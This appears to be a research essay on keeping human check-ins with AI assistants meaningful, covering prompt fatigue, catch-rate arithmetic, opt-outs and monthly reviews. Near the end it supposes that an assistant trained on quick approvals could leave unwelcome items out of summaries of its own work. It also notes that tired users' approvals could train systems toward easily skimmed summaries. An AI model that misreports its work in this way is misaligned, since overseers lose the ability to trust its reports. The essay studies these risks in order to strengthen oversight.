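| Deciding first | Correct judgement | About an hour | More time, and people dislike it |
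| Review of whole plans | How often users refuse | Not tested over time | Later steps may depart from the plan |

Reducing false alarms ranks first because two independent kinds of evidence support it. In the 62 laboratory comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined, people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Removing harmless prompts makes the bad ones less rare. The gap between malware and certificate warnings also supports this in real use. The evidence still lacks an experiment that removes false alarms for some people and then compares how well everyone handles the same important prompts.

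Removing false alarms takes a lot of work. Google's security experts read more than 2,000 error reports by hand over several months, then wrote rules that could identify the cause of two thirds of all reports. According to Acer and colleagues, more than half of the errors came from the user's device or network rather than the website. A computer whose clock is wrong, for example, can treat a valid certificate as expired. The team made four changes to Chrome that it expected to replace about a quarter of the warnings, some with messages that help the user fix the problem. That estimate does not cover how carefully people would read the remaining warnings.

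Before releasing a feature, designers can also limit how many prompts it will show. Akhawe and Felt recommend estimating how often any new warning will appear. Google (2025) did this for its warning about unencrypted sites by running a trial before making the warning the default.

Varying a prompt's appearance is the only design that kept people's measured catch rate high for weeks on their own devices. It ranks below reducing false alarms because the result comes from one research group and about a hundred students.

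Forced responses come next because a second team has confirmed that one of them, swiping over the key text, helps people notice a change. No test of forced responses has lasted longer than one session.

The experiment on remembered decisions was far larger than any of these, but it ranks lower because removing repeated warnings could by itself account for nearly all of the rise in adherence. Removing them is still worthwhile because it saves people time, whether or not they read the remaining warnings more carefully.

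Stored approvals need a way to end. Chrome deletes one after a week, when the user clears her browsing history, or when the site later presents a valid certificate. Google also added a button for revoking approvals, but few people would know they need it. When Weinberger and Felt asked how long Chrome remembers a decision, 49% of Australians and 60% of Americans said they didn't know. An assistant should therefore list its standing approvals and cancel one when its circumstances change. For example, permission to renew an insurance policy at £310 shouldn't cover a renewal at £450.

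The evidence for tiers of severity comes mainly from a non-randomized comparison of two hospitals. Severity labels alone didn't reduce overrides at van der Sijs's hospital, so how a system uses its tiers probably matters more than naming them. Google (2024) introduced two tiers of download warnings in Chrome, with different icons, colours and text for suspicious and dangerous files. It reports that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them faster, but it also gave the warnings more space and clearer wording, so the tiers may explain only part of the improvement.

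A top tier can also remove the approval button. Claude Code's automatic review never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site, and a user who wants to take one has to do it herself or leave that mode. The block protects people who would have approved without reading, but Strom's warfarin trial showed that a block can do harm when it also stops the rare person who needs to proceed.

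Planted tests rank low because their benefit in the laboratory was narrow and the long airport study had no comparison group. Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A reviewer could get good at spotting tests without getting better at spotting mistakes.

Asking people to decide first suits check-ins better than most of the other designs because it works even when only the user knows the right answer. But it ranks low because the experiments lasted about an hour and contained many errors. A three-month trial with one household would reveal more about its lasting value than another single-session experiment with two hundred people.

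The evidence for reviewing whole plans is the weakest, because nobody has checked whether Claude Code's users, who reject many plans, are rejecting the right ones. People can also trust a plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Someone could approve a sensible plan and then overlook a harmful step that wasn't in it.

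Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review as another way to group decisions. The agent finishes a unit of work and then presents all its changes together, so the user judges what it did instead of what it intended. This would suit a month of changes to the household budget, which she can still undo. For payments, the assistant would have to prepare the whole batch and wait for her approval before sending any money.

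### How often to ask

Most of these designs aim to make people read each question more carefully, but a designer also has to decide how many questions to ask. Suppose an assistant handles 100 matters a week, ranks them by risk and asks its user about the k riskiest. Let s(k) be the share of the important matters that are among those k, and c(k) the catch rate when she gets k questions. The share of important matters that she catches is then

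s(k) × c(k)

Asking more questions raises s, because fewer important matters slip past without a question. It probably lowers c, because she reads each question less carefully. The values below are made up to illustrate the trade-off:

| Questions per week (k) | Important matters included, s(k) | Catch rate, c(k) | Important matters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
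| 20 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With these numbers, five questions are better than one, because a single question leaves out most of the important matters. But a user who is asked about everything catches only a third as many important matters as a user who is asked five questions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a coding agent's reviewer and also found that more requests help at first and then hurt, but acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire as requests pile up.

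Asking more hurts once c falls proportionally faster than s rises. For a step from k₁ to k₂ questions, this means

c(k₁)/c(k₂) > s(k₂)/s(k₁)

As the number of questions rises from 5 to 20, s grows by a factor of 1.42 while c shrinks by a factor of 1.67, so the share the user catches drops by 15%. Comparing these factors is safer than comparing percentages, because a 42% rise in s and a 40% fall in c could be mistaken for a small gain.

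Ancker's study gives a rough idea of how steeply c might fall. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit accepted 30% fewer of them. If catch rates fell as quickly, an extra question would have to raise s by about 43% to be worth asking. However, acceptance isn't the same as a catch rate, and the clinicians with more reminders may have differed in other ways.

A better prompt can change the best number of questions. Twenty questions would beat five if the user caught more than about 35% of the bad ones, rather than the assumed 30%. In the app experiment, the final catch rate was 1.38 times as high when the warning's appearance changed as when it stayed fixed. The same improvement at 20 questions would raise the user's catch rate, c, from 30% to 41%, and she would catch 35% of all important matters. The better prompt might also raise her catch rate at five questions, so the designer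 would have to measure both.

The advantage of asking less depends on whether the assistant can tell which matters are important. An assistant that chose its five questions by price alone might never ask about the insurance policy that doesn't cover the bicycle. If its ranking were no better than chance, five questions would include 5% of the important matters and twenty would include 20%. At the same catch rates, she would catch 2.5% of them with five questions, 6% with twenty and 10% with a hundred. An assistant that can't rank well should therefore ask more often, even though its user will read less carefully.

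Even with a good ranking, at five questions a week, 40% of the important matters go ahead without the user. When those matters depend on her preferences, the assistant has to guess.

Developers could measure both curves instead of assuming them. They could randomly assign some users to get five questions a week and others twenty for several months, and show everyone a monthly summary of all the assistant's decisions. Users could then mark the decisions they would have wanted to make themselves or would have made differently. Marks on decisions the assistant made without asking would help estimate s, and marks on decisions users had approved would help estimate c.

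## Whether an assistant's opt-out check-ins would become a formality

Nobody seems to have run such a trial, so the closest evidence comes from chatbots that interrupt long conversations to suggest a break or remind users that no human is answering. These messages don't require a decision about a task. But like check-ins, they repeat, appear unless someone turns them off, and are meant to keep users in control of something they might otherwise drift into.

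### Reminders that chatbots already show

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. According to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI uses a pop-up in long sessions to ask users whether this is a good time for a break. The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither label mentions stopping, so a record of the clicks wouldn't show who took a break.

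New York and California require companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, to give users reminders. New York's rule is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), and an unofficial copy of California's is in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

| | ChatGPT | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the reminder | People in long sessions | All users of AI companions | Users the operator knows are minors |
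| When | OpenAI decides | When a conversation starts (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | At least every three hours |
| Message | Is this a good time for a break? | The user isn't communicating with a human | Take a break, and the chatbot isn't human |
| Off switch | The announcement mentions none | The section provides none | The reminder is on "by default" |

The words "by default" suggest that somebody may switch the Californian reminder off, but the law doesn't specify who. Adults in California get a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. An earlier draft analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would have required the reminder every three hours for all users.

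No one has published results showing what effect these measures have, and OpenAI's announcement contains no figures. From July 2027, operators in California must send the state annual reports, but the law limits those reports to crisis referrals and suicide protocols, so they won't show whether teenagers take breaks.

New York has required its notice since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Under the reading rule, the notice's value is close to zero, because nearly everyone who opens a companion app knows that it is software. Someone who uses one every day will see the notice at least 365 times a year. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate prescribed the exact sentences and a minimum type size. The final law lets the operator choose and vary the wording, but different wording wouldn't give the user any new information.

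Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defends the notice on other grounds. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he grants that users know they are talking to an AI, but argues that the interruption itself slows emotional attachment. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper from February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that they cite studies in which people formed strong attachments while fully aware that their companion wasn't human. They also worry that a reminder could make an isolated person feel lonelier, and call for research on when to send or pause reminders.

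There are no data on chatbots, so the next best evidence comes from screen-time prompts. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, summarise studies of goal reminders, time limits and delays before an app opens. These measures reduced distraction and mindless scrolling and helped people use their phones more deliberately, but often annoyed them. The summary doesn't cover how long the benefits lasted. Chen and Gero also stress that screen-time prompts have a different purpose, since they can succeed by driving people away from the app. A check-in fails if it annoys the account holder so much that she leaves everything to the assistant.

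Chen and Gero also ran their own experiment, in which 24 people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that were harder to use. In one version, participants had to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. In another, the reply stayed blurred unless they held down four keys at once. All six versions took longer, felt like more work and made people feel more strongly that the text was theirs, while the effects on memory were less consistent. Even holding down keys increased the feeling of ownership, so survey results about check-ins could be misleading. Users may report feeling more in charge because the assistant made them work harder.

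### How check-ins on life decisions differ from permission prompts

Some existing assistants could ask better questions than these. *Work Agents* (2026) describes Claude Duet, an experimental release from October 2026 that keeps working on delegated tasks while the user is away and notifies her when the work is finished or needs a decision. If the household's assistant worked this way and checked in only about decisions that affect how the family lives, such as the loan to the brother, its check-ins would differ from permission prompts in four ways. Only some of these differences would help keep the account holder's attention.

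Opt-out check-ins could be rare, since few households face more than a handful of important choices in a month, whereas a coding agent may need hundreds of approvals in a day. At that rate, people would have little chance to become habituated or to start saying yes automatically, and they would not be overloaded. This advantage disappears if the assistant also asks about every electricity bill in the same format, because habituation spreads to prompts that look alike.

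The check-ins also concern the person's own aims. She knows things about her brother that the assistant doesn't, and she has to live with the result. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than individual commands, which fits the idea that people engage when a question is about what they want.

But some decisions are tempting to hand over because they matter so much. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In many of these conversations, people asked what they should say or do, accepted the answer and came back for the next instruction. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help users think through questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" without giving an answer. That is a kind of check-in, and users who came for an answer may not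 welcome it.

A check-in with no right answer, such as whether to lend someone money, isn't a false alarm just because the user says yes, so she has less reason to conclude that the assistant asks needlessly. But nobody can prove her wrong, and a careless yes looks like generosity, even to her. She therefore has less reason to read more carefully next time, as a developer probably would if he lost files by carelessly approving a dangerous command.

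Harm that builds up slowly is hard to notice from individual check-ins. Suppose an assistant declines a user's invitations in busy weeks and checks in each time. Each refusal is sensible, so she could read every prompt carefully and still approve them all. After two years, her friends have stopped inviting her. Sharma and colleagues describe how such effects compound, as someone who acts against her values ends up in situations that reflect them less and may not notice. Improving the individual prompts can't fix this, so the assistant would have to show her the whole series of refusals.

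### When an unread check-in is worse than none

On the most pessimistic view, people will stop reading check-ins, as they have stopped reading most other prompts, and the check-ins will then do harm because everyone assumes somebody is reading them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes this argument about government offices, where he expects human review to become "procedural theater". In his own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors.

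The same thing could happen in the household. If the account holder complains about the insurance, the assistant's maker can point out that she approved it. Her husband may stop looking at their joint account because he believes she checks every payment. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the problem could get worse over time, though they don't claim to have observed this. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems, so tired users who approve any confident, easily skimmed summary would train the assistant to write more of them, making later check-ins even easier to approve without thinking.

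The reply is that a check-in which people read occasionally still stops something, and it does net harm only if others relax because of it. The size of that risk depends on the catch rate. Let c be the share of unwanted decisions that the user stops. If the check-in leads the maker to relax other safeguards, the user ends up with more unwanted decisions than before once the assistant proposes more than

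1/(1 − c)

times as many of them. With a catch rate of 10%, a rise of 11% is enough to cancel the benefit. With a catch rate of 60%, the assistant would have to propose two and a half times as many. False assurance is therefore a serious danger for weak check-ins and a remote one for good ones. A cautious maker would keep all other safeguards as strict as if nobody read the check-ins, and wouldn't treat a one-second "yes" as evidence that the user liked the decision.

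### Whether useful questions keep their effect

A more hopeful view is that people stop heeding prompts only when the prompts are frequent and uninformative. Most of the failures in hospitals, browsers and coding agents involved prompts that were frequent or uninformative, and often both. Malware warnings and the gene-based painkiller alerts were rare and usually worth reading, and people kept heeding them. If this view is right, the account holder will keep reading two good questions a week for years.

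It also has some support from theory, because each of the four causes of unread prompts requires repetition, a high volume of prompts or a history of pointless ones. But nobody has tested it on life decisions, and the prompts that people kept reading don't show whether rarity or usefulness alone would be enough. The assistant also doesn't control the phone's other notifications, which can make people stop noticing questions that look similar, even if the assistant asks only twice a week.

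A harder problem for this view is that the questions become less informative as the assistant improves. In the insurance example, the open question was worth an extra minute of the account holder's time because it had a one-in-five chance of revealing a preference that would save her 20 minutes. After three years, the assistant may know her so well that the chance is one in fifty. The question then saves her 24 seconds on average but still takes a minute. It stops being worthwhile once the chance drops below one in twenty.

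The assistant could ask less often, as people who take the hopeful view recommend, but then she gets less practice at deciding. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is when she has to step in. If the assistant asked about the pension only once a year, she would not have thought about money since the last time it asked.

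Better explanations are an obvious remedy. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the whole problem is a matter of tooling, and they partly agree. Clearer interfaces help, but people rarely study every detail of an explanation, and a wrong explanation can anchor their judgement. Explanations also depend on the abilities that long use of AI may wear down. According to a Stanford analysis that Spatola cites, explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, above all when following the explanation is easier than doing the task and the person has a reason to check. The question about the bicycle would probably meet the first condition, but a four-page comparison of pension funds wouldn't.

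### Justified trust and the ability to step back in

Perhaps it doesn't matter much if people read less. Someone who has used the same accountant for twenty years no longer checks every line of her tax return, and few people would say that she has lost control of her life. She has seen the accountant's work, she has better things to do, and she can switch to another accountant. Under the reading rule, her scrutiny should fall as errors become rarer. Sharma and colleagues also reject the idea that deferring to somebody is harmful in itself. Adults sometimes hand over authority voluntarily, and the harm depends on whether this leads to false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions that conflict with their own values.

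Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to AI agents just as they learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete. They mainly answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in advance. Following a plan of many steps while the agent carries it out is much harder than judging a web page. They also argue that agents' abilities are changing too quickly for people to adapt. This argument is less convincing for a household, since a model upgrade doesn't make gas bills harder to understand, though it may widen the range of tasks the assistant handles.

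Even with permission to step back in, the account holder has to notice that something has gone wrong, remember enough to take over, and still have something to take over. She can do all three when an assistant picks her electricity tariff, because the bill shows the price, anyone can compare tariffs, and she can switch next month. She may not be able to do any of them when an assistant answers her friends' messages.

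Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether her trust is justified. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above the baseline where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. People who don't realise that something went wrong have no reason to complain. The share was well below the baseline where users had evidently acted against their own values, partly because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify those conversations. An assistant that took high ratings as proof of justified trust would be most mistaken about the users whose beliefs were most distorted.

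Spatola found that people who came to trust a system while it worked well kept trusting it after it stopped working well. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of what people would hand over to AI agents, cautions that its participants' preferences may change once they experience real errors and benefits, and calls for studies that follow people over time. Without such studies, no one can say how many users who stop reading check-ins have good reason to.

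This argument is strong for chores but weak for decisions that express what someone values or that change too slowly to notice. If the case for reading less depends on the account holder being able to step back in, the designer should make sure the assistant protects that ability, for example by keeping old records readable and warning her before a choice becomes hard to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, which for her could mean choosing one insurance policy a year by herself.

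### Leaving the review to software

If people review badly, software could do it for them. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped about six times as many planted commands as the testers did, and it didn't tire. Software could also review personal decisions. *Work Agents* discusses "human digital twins", systems that try to reflect a particular person's judgement in new situations. Such a system could review each proposed decision as the account holder would on a good day. If she refuses loans to her brother in the months after he changes jobs, the system would apply that rule even when she was tired.

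This is the hardest position to answer, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes rather than abilities. If the software always chose what she would have chosen, her actions would match her values, and by their definition she would have lost nothing. They also suggest that assistants that remember a user's values could make distortion less likely.

The first reply is that people need a way to know whether the software is right. *Work Agents* proposes measuring how often the system agrees with the person's own decisions when both have comparable information. That requires her to keep making some decisions. If she stops, the software has only old choices to learn from, and it may go on refusing her brother's requests years after they have become closer. Prediction therefore can't replace check-ins completely, though it could make them much rarer.

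The second reply is that people partly work out what they value by deciding. Someone may not know how much she minds lending her brother money until she has to answer him. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover her own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her, however good its intentions. This may not persuade a reader who cares only about outcomes, but the first reply still applies, since nobody has shown that software can predict these choices well.

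Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that vigilant oversight will become unnecessary as training makes AI systems follow human preferences more closely. They answer that these preferences are often those of tired users who like fluent and agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. They wrote 360 prompts that tempt a model to take over a user's judgement, and used a standard preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering answers. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that ordinary training won't solve the problem on its own.

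Automated review should still take over most permission prompts, because it prevents harmful actions better than a distracted person does. But leaving the loan to automated review as well would take that decision away from the account holder.

### Who would switch the check-ins off

An off switch changes who is left to receive check-ins. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 400 read most check-ins and 600 approve without reading. Half of the non-readers and a tenth of the readers switch them off:

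| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users with check-ins on | 1,000 | 660 |
| Of these, users who read them | 400 | 360 |
| Share who read them | 40% | 55% |

The company could announce that attention has risen by 15 percentage points, although fewer people are reading than before. To avoid this mistake, it should count the people who left along with those who stayed.

Opt-out check-ins are meant to keep people deciding, but the first to opt out may be the most fatigued, who may also have handed over the most decisions. Still, someone who was approving every payment unread gives up very little by opting out. She loses the chance that a later check-in would have caught her eye, but her husband and the assistant's maker can no longer wrongly believe that she reviews the payments.

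People who don't opt out aren't necessarily interested in the check-ins either. On the German shopping site, the preset determined the answer for most visitors in the comparison. Many users would keep check-ins only because they were on by default, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that anyone reads them.

Removing the opt-out would keep everyone in the statistics, but it would work against the purpose of a check-in, which is to let people make their own decisions, including the decision to hand over the household bills. People who couldn't opt out would also practise dismissing the prompt every day, as doctors do with alerts they can't turn off. New York's notice to all users is easier to defend, because a sentence at the start of a conversation takes almost no time and leaves every decision with the user. A compulsory check-in would need a much stronger reason for adults who have understood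 what they are giving up.

The assistant could offer a partial or temporary opt-out. It could let the account holder switch off check-ins about bills but keep those about loans, or offer her fewer check-ins before offering her none. It could also let her choice expire after six months and ask once whether she still wants to opt out. Some users would probably resume check-ins, just as some people heeded a Chrome warning they had dismissed a month earlier.

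When an assistant checks whether to renew a delegation, it has to ask about the delegation as a whole. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, found that people objected when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they couldn't answer, but didn't mind approval requests in themselves. One user took the repeated requests as a sign that he had set up the agent wrongly.

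Someone is most likely to look for the opt-out just after a pointless question has interrupted her, when she is thinking about that question and not about the loan. The assistant could respect her choice at once, then confirm it with her in a quiet moment a day later, with a short list of the decisions it will now make alone. If the savings also belong to her husband, he should be able to keep his own check-ins even if she turns hers off.

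### Twenty confirmations a day or one review a month

Suppose the assistant takes on more of the household's affairs and asks for 20 confirmations a day, or 600 in a 30-day month. If the account holder reads each one for 20 seconds, she spends three hours and 20 minutes a month on them. If she taps "yes" after three seconds, she still spends 30 minutes.

She could use the same 30 minutes for one monthly review of what she has handed over. It might look like this:

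| Handed over | What the assistant did in November | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Made 41 payments | Two subscriptions that nobody has used since August |
| Savings | Moved £600 to the savings account | The holiday fund has stopped growing |
| Insurance | Renewed the home policy | The excess rose from £150 to £300 |
| Invitations | Declined nine of eleven | In the spring she accepted most of them |

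The assistant would then ask which of these she would have decided differently and which she wants to take back. Each refusal was reasonable by itself, so the daily confirmations could not have revealed what the last row shows.

To compare the two designs, let d be the share of unwanted decisions that she stops with daily confirmations. For the monthly review, let v be the share that shows up in the summary, m the share of those that she notices, and u the share of those that she can still undo. The review prevents more unwanted outcomes if

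v × m × u > d

Suppose she would have decided six of the month's 600 matters differently. All the values below are assumptions:

| | Daily confirmations | Monthly review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or reviews per year | 7,300 | 12 |
| Unwanted decisions she could see | 6 | 4 |
| Unwanted decisions she notices | 0.6 (10%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Unwanted decisions she stops or undoes | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The review does twice as well here, even though it does not show a third of the problems and comes too late for half of those she notices. The late discoveries still help, because she can change the rule for December. But if u were below a quarter, meaning she could undo fewer than a quarter of the decisions she noticed, the daily confirmations would prevent more problems, even if she read them carelessly.

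The review therefore can't cover the loan to the brother or anything else that is hard to undo. The assistant would have to ask about those before acting, probably a few times a month. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* reports that OpenClaw users found a similar division useful. They set limits before the agent started or reviewed the outcome afterwards. They judged success by outcomes such as outreach that worked, so the study can't show how many unwanted actions they overlooked.

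Repetition is probably a smaller risk than overload or a run of reviews with nothing to change. In the third year, she would be on only about her thirtieth monthly review, roughly as many prompts as she would otherwise see in a day and a half. Chrome's certificate warnings were about as rare for most users and kept their effect, though turning back from a web page takes far less effort than thinking about a month's decisions. A review that lists all 600 actions would overload her, and after half a year of reviews with nothing to change, she would learn that they aren't worth opening.

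The assistant also writes the summary of its own work, so if its training rewards quick approval, it may learn to leave out the row about invitations. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. Here, separate software could check the summaries against the bank statements and the calendar. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. For example, if the insurance excess doubles and she doesn't open the details, she may not be reading the summaries.

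Even then, the assistant couldn't tell a contented user from an inattentive one. After several months without a change, it could pick one decision from the list, hide its own choice and ask her to make it herself. If she picks the home policy with the lower excess, her choice would show that her silence wasn't agreement.
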